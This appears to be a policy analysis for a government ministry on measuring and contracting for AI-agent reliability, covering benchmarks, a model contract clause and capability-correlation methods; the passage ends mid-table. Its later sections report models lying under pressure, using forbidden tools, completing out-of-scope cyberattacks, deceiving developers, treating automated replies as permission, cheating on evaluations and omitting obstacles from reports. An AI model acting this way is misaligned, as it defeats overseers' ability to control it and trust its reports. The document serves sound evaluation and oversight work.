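Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents became better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but improved little in consistency or in telling which of their own answers were wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores for all 15 agents on both benchmarks.

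| Measure | Lowest of the 15 | Highest of the 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Harm severity | 0.39 | 0.88 |

Whether the gains are small depends partly on the scale. The least reliable agent was 0.31 short of a perfect score and the most reliable was 0.13 short, so the shortfall more than halved. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that a straight-line projection would take agents to perfect reliability in about three years. They don't believe it, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

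The overall score also isn't independent of accuracy. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability (measured by the Brier score), and leaves out safety so that a good average cannot hide a rare disaster. All seven agents with accuracy above 60% scored at least 0.80 overall, but only one of the eight less accurate agents did. If a contract required "overall reliability of 0.80", a supplier could therefore meet part of the requirement by improving accuracy. The ministry would do better to set separate thresholds for the metrics it cares about.

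Agents with nearly equal accuracy can differ a good deal on those metrics. Two agents in the tracker were right 50.3% and 49.9% of the time. The first coped better with reworded instructions (0.96 against 0.87) but was less consistent (0.55 against 0.67). Some of that difference may be chance, since one of the benchmarks had only 26 tasks.

The safety scores also depend on an older model, GPT-4o, which read the records and judged which rules each agent had broken, so the scores include any mistakes it made. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also tested the models on each benchmark with only one set of supporting software.

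### Where consistency stops being independent

Two agents that perform equally well can differ in outcome consistency. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of attempts. One always solves the same seven tasks in ten and always fails the other three, so every task scores 1 and its outcome consistency is 1. The other has a 70% chance of solving each task, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16. The ministry could give the consistent agent the seven kinds of task it can do and keep the other three for caseworkers, but it would have to check all of the inconsistent agent's work.

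The inconsistent agent's expected score is 0.16 if it attempts each task a very large number of times. With five attempts per task, the expected score rises to about 0.33, because an agent will sometimes succeed or fail all five times by luck. A contract that sets a consistency threshold should therefore also state the number of attempts.

Higher accuracy leaves less room for inconsistency. To see how much, let a be the agent's average success rate over all tasks, and let d be the difference between its success rate on a particular task and that average. Since p = a + d,

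(2p − 1)² = (2a − 1)² + 4(2a − 1)d + 4d².

Across all tasks, the differences d cancel out, so the middle term averages zero. This leaves

outcome consistency = (2a − 1)² + 4 × the average of d².

A square is never negative, so consistency cannot fall below (2a − 1)². It reaches that minimum when the agent has the same chance of success on every task.

| Average accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
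|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

Any agent with 95% accuracy would score 0.81 on outcome consistency even if its developer did nothing about consistency. Only three of the 15 agents in the study scored higher. Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that capable models will be reliable anyway by arguing that it holds only in the limit of perfect accuracy. It certainly holds there, but for outcome consistency it is already strong at 95% accuracy.

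The formula treats success and failure symmetrically, so frequent failure also raises the minimum consistency score. The least accurate agent in the tracker succeeded on 16.7% of attempts but scored 0.80 for consistency. Its low accuracy alone guaranteed a score of at least 0.44.

An official can correct for this by calculating how far an agent's score has moved from the minimum towards 1, as a fraction of the whole distance. At 95% accuracy, an agent that always fails the same five tasks in 100 has a corrected score of 1, while one that is equally likely to fail any task has a corrected score of 0. Their uncorrected scores of 1 and 0.81 make the agents look much more alike than they are in practice. If the ministry handles 10,000 tasks, each agent makes about 500 errors, but only the first agent's errors all fall on kinds of task that the ministry can learn not to give it.

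Ratios have a similar limit. Accuracy with the original wording can't exceed 100%, so an agent that completes 95% of the reworded tasks must score at least 0.95 on prompt robustness. High accuracy on the original wording alone doesn't guarantee a high score, because an agent could complete 99% of tasks as written and only half of them after rewording. But a supplier that keeps improving performance under every wording will eventually meet the required ratio.

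High performance doesn't guarantee any such minimum for compliance with a fixed limit on conduct. A model could complete all 100 tasks and open closed files in every one. High performance also doesn't guarantee a good score on measures of how a model behaves when it fails, but it makes those measures harder to estimate. If a model fails three tasks in 300, the ministry can't learn much about how it usually fails.

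### How a supplier could meet each requirement emptily

A model that refuses every task opens no closed files, so it meets the fixed limit. It also scores 1 for outcome consistency, because it fails every time. Under Princeton University's *Methodology*, it scores 1 for harm severity as well, because it commits no violations. Each form of requirement therefore needs a second one that a model cannot meet by refusing every task.

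| Form | How a supplier could meet it emptily | Second requirement that prevents this |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on conduct | The model refuses everything | A minimum completion rate |
| Ratio to its own baseline | The model does equally badly with both wordings | A minimum completion rate with the original wording |
| Measure conditional on failure | The model marks every task for checking | A limit on how much correct work it marks |
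| Comparison at equal capability | The old version was just as bad | A fixed limit that applies to every version |
| Disclosure or audit | The supplier fully documents a bad model | Thresholds for conduct, and a right to suspend use |

The minimum completion rate needs a rule for counting refusals. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and passes the case to a person. That is sensible, but it gives a supplier a reason to describe every refusal as caution. The ministry can prevent this by listing in advance the kinds of case that need a person and counting a refusal in any other case as an incomplete task.

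A fixed limit can also be meaningless if the testers give the model access only to the files it needs. The test has to let the model at least try to open the files that are off limits.

An agent's harm severity score can improve while it does more harm, because the score averages the severity of violations and ignores how many there are. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in two tasks out of 100, severely both times, and scores 0. After an update, it still commits those two violations and adds eight minor ones. The average weight falls from 1 to 0.4, so the score rises to 0.60. Similarly, in the tracker, an agent that broke rules in 14% of tasks scored 0.73 for harm severity, while one that broke them in 3% scored 0.50, even though the second agent was safer on the study's combined measure (0.98 against 0.92). A requirement on severity therefore also needs a limit on how often violations happen.

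A developer can meet a disclosure requirement simply by producing documents, but disclosure can also expose errors that no score would show. When the Princeton team audited its own test software, it found three ways for agents to find the GAIA answers. The answers were in a file that the agents could open, the file paths contained the benchmark's name, and in many cases agents went straight to websites with copies of the answers. Anyone who had seen only the accuracy figures would have credited the agents with solving those tasks. Four outside readers also noticed that the published formula for outcome consistency gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, and the team corrected it to the version above.

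Incident reports need a similar check. Pan and colleagues point out that a count of incidents can't be converted to a rate unless someone also records how much the system was used. Twelve oversteps in 1,000 tasks would be alarming, but twelve in a million might not be, so the supplier should report the number of tasks along with the number of oversteps. A supplier that doesn't look for oversteps will have none to report, even if it is honest, so the ministry also needs the right to run its own tests.

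Even a model that met all five requirements and those that accompany them might not deserve trust with everything. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users never intended, and that developers can optimise for reliability scores without fixing the causes of failure. They treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for deploying an agent.

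### A model clause

Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, the conditions of use, and evidence. The evidence may no longer hold after a supplier changes the model, its instructions or its tools, so the affected parts need new tests. They also recommend enforcing permissions through separate controls that an agent cannot override. At the ministry, software can block the model from opening closed files, while the tests count how often it tries.

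The conditions of use matter because scores don't carry over well from one kind of work to another. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. The ministry should therefore test models on its own casework rather than accept a supplier's general figures.

The numbers in the clause are examples. An outcome consistency of 0.80 is demanding, since only five of the 15 agents reached it. The limit of three attempts in 300 tasks is less strict than it looks, because a model that tries to open closed files in 2% of tasks on average would still pass about 15% of the time. Model A, at 10%, would have almost no chance of passing. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without human review, so a ministry whose caseworkers check every result could relax some of the figures. A body that funds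 research could use the same text with "grant holder" in place of "supplier".

> 1. Scope. This clause applies to the listed kinds of casework and to the model, instructions and tools that the ministry has tested together. The ministry will test them on 300 different tasks that the supplier has not seen.
> 2. Performance. The model must complete at least 70% of the tasks correctly. A task that it passes to a caseworker counts as complete only if it is on the ministry's list of cases that need a person.
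> 3. Limits on conduct. In one run of the 300 tasks, the model may try to open a closed file in no more than three, counting attempts that other software blocks. The supplier must provide software that blocks every such attempt and that the model cannot override.
> 4. Changed conditions. With reworded instructions, the model must complete at least 95% as many tasks as with the original wording. Over five runs of each task, its outcome consistency must be at least 0.80.
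> 5. Errors. The model must mark for a caseworker to check at least 80% of the tasks that it gets wrong and no more than 10% of those that it gets right.
> 6. Updates. The supplier must tell the ministry before it changes the model, its instructions or its tools, and must not put the change into use until the ministry has repeated the affected tests. On the tasks that both versions complete, the new version must not try to open closed files more often than the old one.
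> 7. Disclosure and audit. The supplier must give the ministry the logs of all its own tests on this casework, including failed ones. Each month it must report how many tasks the model handled and in how many it tried to open a closed file. An auditor whom the ministry chooses may inspect the records and repeat any test.
> 8. Remedies. The model must meet every threshold, and a better result on one does not make up for failing another. If the model or the supplier fails any part of this clause, the ministry may suspend use and withhold payment until it has confirmed that the supplier has corrected the failure.

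## Testing whether a trustworthiness measure only tracks capability

Suppliers who bid for the ministry's contract will probably cite results from public benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. A benchmark can have "truthful" or "ethics" in its name and still mostly measure capability. A supplier could raise its score on such a benchmark just by offering a larger model.

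*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to test whether a safety measure only tracks capability, by comparing scores across many models. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. The paper counts honesty, fairness and resistance to misuse as part of safety, so the method also works for most measures of trustworthiness.

### Calculating a capability correlation

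1. Choose a group of models and collect their scores on several benchmarks of general capability. Ren and colleagues used 12, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. Standardise each benchmark by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Otherwise a benchmark with widely spread scores would count for more than the others.
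3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the benchmarks that spreads the models out the most. A model's total on this sum is its capability score.
4. Score the same models on the trustworthiness measure, reversing it if necessary so that a higher score is better.
5. Rank the models on both scores and calculate the Spearman correlation between the rankings. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

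The result is the measure's capability correlation. The following table gives an example with five invented models. Its last two columns show measures the ministry might use: a quiz on data-protection rules, and the percentage of tasks in which the model opened only permitted files.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Quiz | Kept to permitted files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 40 | 50 | −2.0 | 52 | 93 |
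| W | 50 | 70 | −0.5 | 61 | 88 |
| X | 70 | 60 | 0.0 | 74 | 98 |
| Y | 60 | 80 | 0.5 | 70 | 90 |
| Z | 80 | 90 | 2.0 | 88 | 95 |

The average score is 60 in maths and 70 in reading, and both have a standard deviation of 14.14. Model W is ten points below average in maths and exactly average in reading, so its standardised scores are −0.71 and 0. When there are only two benchmarks and their scores rise together, the first principal component gives each a weight of 0.71. W's capability score is therefore 0.71 × (−0.71) + 0.71 × 0, or −0.5.

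If there are no ties, the Spearman correlation for n models is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)).

For five models, this simplifies to 1 minus a twentieth of the sum of the squared rank differences. Models V to Z rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on the quiz. Two models' ranks differ by one place, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. On keeping to permitted files, the models rank 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. The squared differences from their capability ranks are 4, 1, 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 14, so the correlation is 0.3.

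The ministry could have used the maths and reading scores to predict the quiz results fairly well, but not to predict which models would keep to their files, since the weakest model did better at that than the second strongest.

Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 82% means a correlation of 0.82, not that capability makes up 82% of a score. They treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks in their study correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

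### What the 2024 study found

Ren and colleagues applied the method to 26 chat models that anyone could download. All of them are old and weak by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not describe current models.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a common misconception | 81.2% |
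| MT-Bench | Giving conversational answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| RuLES, basic | Following simple rules in a written scenario | 41.6% |
| RuLES, red team | Following such rules when a user tries to get round them | 16.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Playing story games without doing harm | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

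About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability. Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA also correlated with the computing power used in training, at 81.6% and 83.1% respectively. A developer could probably have raised both scores by training with more computing power, without doing any work on ethics or honesty.

ETHICS, like the data-protection quiz, tests what a model knows. The sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI benchmarks test how a model is inclined to behave, and the more capable models tended to do worse on them. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and inclination as a possible explanation, but warn against using it to predict a correlation that nobody has calculated.

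Small changes to a test can greatly change its correlation with capability. The TruthfulQA figure of 81.2% is for multiple-choice questions. When models wrote their own answers and were graded only on truthfulness, the correlation was 32.8%. It rose to 72.9% when the answers also had to be informative, so that "I have no comment" no longer earned full credit. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, has one set of questions in which the text supplies the answer and another in which it doesn't. The correlation was 76.8% for the first set and −37.3% for the second. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the first set as a safety measure, since the benchmark's creators had included it only for comparison.

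A strongly negative correlation with capability rules out safetywashing, because a developer can't improve the score by making the model more capable. But it gives the ministry as little new information as a strongly positive one. At −87.5%, the biosecurity score largely ranks models by capability in reverse order, and a model with very little knowledge can do well on it.

A rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences between scores. Five models that score 90.1, 90.2, 90.3, 90.4 and 90.5 could have a perfect capability correlation even though nobody would notice the difference in use. The MACHIAVELLI scores barely changed between models, so the −49.9% correlation reflects small differences in conduct.

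### Why the Brier score mostly tracks accuracy

The Brier score is a common way to measure calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. It averages the squared gap between the probability a model gave and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. On two-option questions, a model that is right with frequency a and always states confidence c has an expected Brier score of

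a × (1 − c)² + (1 − a) × c².

Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.6. It is perfectly calibrated, and its score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Another model is right 90% of the time but always gives a confidence of 1. Caseworkers get no warning about the 10% of its answers that are wrong, yet its score is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, which is much better.

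Rearranging the formula shows why:

Brier score = a × (1 − a) + (a − c)².

| Model | Part due to accuracy | Part due to poor calibration | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time, confidence 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Right 90% of the time, confidence 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Perfect calibration would improve the overconfident model's score by only 0.01. Calibration error leaves out the part of the score due to accuracy. In this simple case it is the gap between a and c, and it correctly ranks the overconfident model as worse.

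Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in real chat models. They compared both measures with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, instead of with the combined capability score. After they reversed both measures so that higher was better, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for calibration error. The correlation for calibration error depends on the questions, though, and on a test of physical common sense it was 47.9%, above their own cut-off for a low correlation.

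The Brier score is still useful for comparing ways of calibrating one model, because the model's accuracy then stays much the same. Across models, the score reflects differences in both calibration and accuracy. This helps explain why the Princeton study's overall reliability score, which includes the Brier score, was not independent of accuracy.

The first model in the table has zero calibration error but states the same confidence for every answer, so a caseworker can't tell which answers to check. A supplier should also report whether the model is more confident when it is right.

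### Newer evidence from agents

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove capability from the measure through its design. Each agent gets a task and two tools for completing it. The instructions forbid one tool and describe the damage it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, and up to 12 messages put growing pressure on the agent to finish, for example by citing a deadline. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool. Even a fairly weak model can operate both tools, so its choice between them mostly reflects propensity.

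Scores across 12 models ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models almost always said no. Most of these failures are therefore like the four cases in which model A broke the ministry's rule even though it could state it.

The correlation between this score and general capability was about 0.10. That fits the view that propensity varies separately from capability, but it is weak evidence because, with only 12 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.6. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the 0.10 refers to safe or unsafe behaviour. It measured capability with LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes for the answers they prefer. Ren and colleagues had classed an earlier version of that ranking as an alignment benchmark and found that its correlation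 with capability was 62.1%.

The models' ranking also depended on what the forbidden tools were called. When the researchers gave these tools harmless-sounding names but kept the warnings, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3% and o3-mini's from 33.2% to 50.8%. This made o4-mini, which had looked safer than o3-mini, look less safe.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four benchmarks of agent safety, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. For one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and labels each record safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Unsafe records make up 52.7% of the set. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time, so its F1 would be

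2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

That score is higher than those of five of the 21 real models with usable results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the harmless records but scored only 0.702 because it missed more of the unsafe ones.

Whether R-Judge looks like a capability test also depends on which score is used. Across 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly labelled safe had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that called every record safe would get a perfect score on the second measure, so a supplier who cited its low correlation would not have proved that R-Judge measures something new.

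AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless, had the highest safety score among the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks. It may have scored as safe on AgentHarm partly because it was unable to complete the tasks, and the score doesn't separate inability from refusal.

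Wang and colleagues checked whether AgentHarm measured anything beyond capability by comparing it with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests when a user tries to trick them. After removing from both rankings what the models' general knowledge would predict, they found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but agreement between two tests of similar conduct is a good sign that AgentHarm scores reflect more than capability or noise.

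Capable models also behaved very differently in a test that gave them fictional chances to blackmail someone or leak information. Among the more capable of 40 models, the share of decisions in which a model did neither ranged from 1% to 100%. The ministry could have predicted very little about a model's behavior from knowing that it was capable.

### Measuring safety and capability together after fine-tuning

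The ministry might fine-tune a model (train it further) on examples of its own casework. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that anyone who tests the safety of a fine-tuned model should measure its capability at the same time. They fine-tuned four small models on tasks such as school science and yes/no reading questions, then gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts.

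Some of the models had learned to answer so briefly that they replied to the unsafe prompts with a single letter or word. These replies made no sense and could hardly help anyone do harm, but an automated judge marked many of them as unsafe. The judge mistook a lack of capability for a lack of safety, the opposite of the error that AgentHarm allows. If the ministry trained a model to answer only "grant" or "refuse", the model's safety score could be meaningless for the same reason.

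Capability also gives researchers a principled way to choose when to stop training and test. In these experiments, harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the training examples and less common later. Accuracy was usually highest at the end of training, and most people would use that version of the model. A researcher who tested after one pass could therefore report damage to a version that few people would deploy. The conclusions also changed with the choice of safety benchmark and automated judge, so a capability score alone doesn't make the safety result dependable.

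### How far to trust the method

The five-model example is too small to rely on. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and 41 of those rankings have a correlation of 0.3 or more with capability. A measure unrelated to capability would therefore reach 0.3 about a third of the time.

Correlations across slightly larger groups of models can mislead too. On seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm safety and the recognition of harmless records in R-Judge, which suggested that models had to trade one kind of safety for the other. On 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation between MMLU, a capability measure, and recognising harmless records also shrank, from 0.85 on the first nine models to 0.16 on the larger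 set.

Even with 26 unrelated models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. For a measured 0.82, the range is about 0.6 to 0.9. The 0.82 for ETHICS is therefore fairly secure evidence of a high correlation for models of that period, but the 40% cut-off can't reliably classify measures that fall near it.

Some of the 26 models were also related. Eight were different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-1.5, and models from one family share much of their training. If a careful developer makes only small models and a careless one makes only large models, conduct will appear to get worse as capability rises, even if capability has no effect on it. Wang and colleagues checked for this by leaving out one developer at a time. The correlation of +0.02 then ranged from −0.22 to +0.39, while the correlation between F1 and MMLU stayed between 0.72 and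 0.82.

A high correlation can also hide real work on safety. If the developers with the most computing power also do the most safety training, safety scores will rise with capability even though capability did not produce all of the gain. Ren and colleagues partly address this by also testing base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. The correlations were still 70.3% for ETHICS and 69.7% for TruthfulQA, which differences in safety training are unlikely to explain.

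Old results become less useful as models and training methods change. Ren and colleagues think that some benchmarks designed to trick language models may once have measured something separate from capability but have since become ordinary capability tests. A benchmark can also become too easy to distinguish between models. Half of the 22 models in the audit refused every harmful request under one well-known trick, so Wang and colleagues averaged the results of three tricks. The tests behind the capability score need checking for the same problem.

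Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that a benefit which comes with capability is still a benefit. A claimant who gets a true answer has no reason to care whether it came from research on honesty or from a larger model. The ministry therefore has good reason to keep a minimum score on the data-protection quiz, because it needs a model that knows the rules. But the argument is a poor reason to count the same benefit twice. If half of the marks in a tender go to capability and half to a trustworthiness measure that has a 0.9 correlation with capability, capability will largely decide both halves.

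The reply also considers only the benefits of greater capability. Models that scored higher on TruthfulQA also contained more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, so an improvement on one benchmark that correlates with capability doesn't show that a model is safer overall. Ren and colleagues therefore want safety researchers to concentrate on problems that greater capability won't solve.

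A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a measure is good. Scores from rolling dice would have a correlation close to zero but would be useless to the ministry. A measure also needs to agree with other evidence about the same conduct, as AgentHarm did with the separate test of harmful requests.

### A reporting checklist

A supplier can use this list when it reports a trustworthiness score, and an official can use it to ask for what is missing.

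1. Say what conduct the benchmark tests, and whether the score reflects what a model knows, what it can do or what it tends to do.
2. Give the scoring rule, and the score of a program that always gives the same answer, refuses everything or fails every task.
3. List the models in the comparison with their developers and release dates, and include current models.
4. Name the capability benchmarks, and check that current models still get different scores on them.
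5. Report the capability correlation with the number of models and a margin of error, and show the scores themselves.
6. Repeat the calculation without each developer in turn and under other reasonable scoring rules, and report the full range of results.
7. Report whether the measure agrees with a second test of the same conduct after adjusting for capability.
8. Compare any claimed improvement with models of equal capability. If a new model scores 88 on the quiz and equally capable models average 86, the supplier can claim two points, even if its previous model scored 70.
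9. For a fine-tuned model, report how well it does its own task, and have a person read a sample of the answers that the automated judge marked unsafe.
10. Date the results, and repeat the tests when the model or the group of comparable models changes.

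## Comparing the conduct of models as capability rises

Suppose the supplier of model A offers the ministry a larger successor at twice the price. The new model will probably complete more casework, but the ministry also wants to know whether it will open fewer closed files. The ministry can't tell this from correlations across many models, because the models differ in much more than capability. It helps to compare a few models, or versions of one model, and check what else changed between them.

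### Honesty and scale

The MASK benchmark tests whether a model states what it believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, describe a set of 1,500 examples, each of which works like this:

1. The researchers choose a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)
2. They ask the model about it three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
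3. In a separate prompt, they put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to state something false, such as drafting a press statement.
4. Another AI model reads all the answers and records which version of the proposition each one supports. A statement under pressure that contradicts the belief counts as a lie.

The benchmark does not count sincere mistakes or evasive answers as lies. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark, lists six kinds of pressure, including requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and stand by a falsehood the model has already stated.

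Among ten leading models of the time, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. Ren and colleagues then compared 27 models by the computing power used to train them. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 87.3%) but lower honesty scores (−59.9%).

The negative figure may overstate how much scale reduces honesty. On this test, a model can lie about a proposition only if it has a consistent belief about it, and larger models gave consistent answers more often. Suppose a small model has beliefs about 50 of 100 propositions and lies about 20 of them, while a large model has beliefs about 90 and lies about 30. The large model gets a lower honesty score, 70% compared with 80%, even though it lied in a smaller share of the cases where it had a belief (33% compared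 with 40%). The 27 models also came from several developers with different training methods, which may explain some of the differences in honesty. The result is therefore better evidence that scale doesn't reliably make models more honest than that it makes them less honest.

A second experiment tested two ways to improve honesty without using a larger model. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised honesty by 12.2% for Llama-2-7B, a small model, and by 8.8% for a larger model in the same family. Adjusting the models' internal representations raised it by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively. Neither method made the models fully honest.

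Ren and colleagues also checked their labels. People who reviewed 150 examples by hand agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time. Errors at that rate could change the order of two models with similar scores, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 63.0% and 26.6%.

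All of these models date from early 2025 or before. The benchmark also counts only false statements, not misleading omissions. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, left known obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Such a report could leave a caseworker with a false belief even if every sentence in it was true.

### Staying within authorised scope

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release to see whether it would stay within the limits of a security exercise. The test ran entirely in simulation, with the filters that normally block harmful cyber activity switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5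 in none.

These figures count completed attacks, so they combine how often a model tries with how often it succeeds. AISI's results would have been almost the same if both newer models had tried in 30% of runs, with Sol succeeding in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. Astra is the more skilled attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time.

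Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. AISI found that Astra also took other unsanctioned actions more often, such as deceiving developers under false identities. Unclear instructions can't be the only cause either, because Astra still occasionally completed an out-of-scope attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to specify which parts of the environment were in scope.

Astra behaved better than the older models in one respect. It often asked for permission before attacking, which they never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The ministry's rule requires a model to ask before sending anything outside the department. For that rule to work, a person would have to answer the requests, and the model would have to treat the lack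 of an answer as a refusal.

OpenAI compared the same two models and reached the opposite conclusion. Its scope test, inspired by the Hugging Face incident in July, gave them difficult or impossible tasks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) reports the results, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds a simulation based on the company's internal coding work.

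| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an attack outside the exercise | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: exceeded its scope on a hard or impossible task | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI: flags for more serious misconduct in over 54,000 coding tasks | – | About half as many as Sol |

Both sets of results could be right. A model can learn to avoid a failure that its developer knows about and still fail in a situation its training did not cover. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how its alignment tests relate to training, and added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. AISI also drew on past incidents to design its test, and acknowledged that assessors still need ways to spot new kinds of failure.

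Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs that the environment was simulated, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. A model might attack more freely if it concluded that nobody could be hurt, or behave better if it suspected a test. The ministry could not learn from either set of results how often Astra would open a closed file during ordinary casework.

In the summer of 2026, agents reached real systems during tests. Anthropic reported four incidents in which an evaluation partner's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. Its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, describes unsanctioned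 action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts at two challenges. Some of it targeted real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

These incidents show that the behaviour is possible outside a simulation, but they are poor evidence of a trend. AISI is unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, so outsiders can't sort the incidents into failures of competence and failures of commitment the way the ministry's evaluators sorted model A's oversteps. Older models might also have caused fewer incidents only because they lacked the skill to reach anything outside the test.

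### How cheating changes measured capability

Another AISI study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), examined whether models cheat more as they become more capable. It defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or rule-breaking shortcut to a goal. The models had to find a hidden sequence of characters in a simulated computer system, and another AI model reviewed the record of each run. The Decoder reports the rates of attempted cheating.

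| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear trend in cheating as capability rises and concluded that the details of a model's training strongly affect how much it cheats. The rate for GPT-5.4 comes from 475 runs, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The reviewing model may also have missed some cheating, so the true rates may be higher.

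Asking the models about their conduct was not a reliable check. They did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI notes that some models may have misunderstood the rules, so these answers don't all count as lies.

Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depends on whether a task completed by cheating counts as a success. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

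| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
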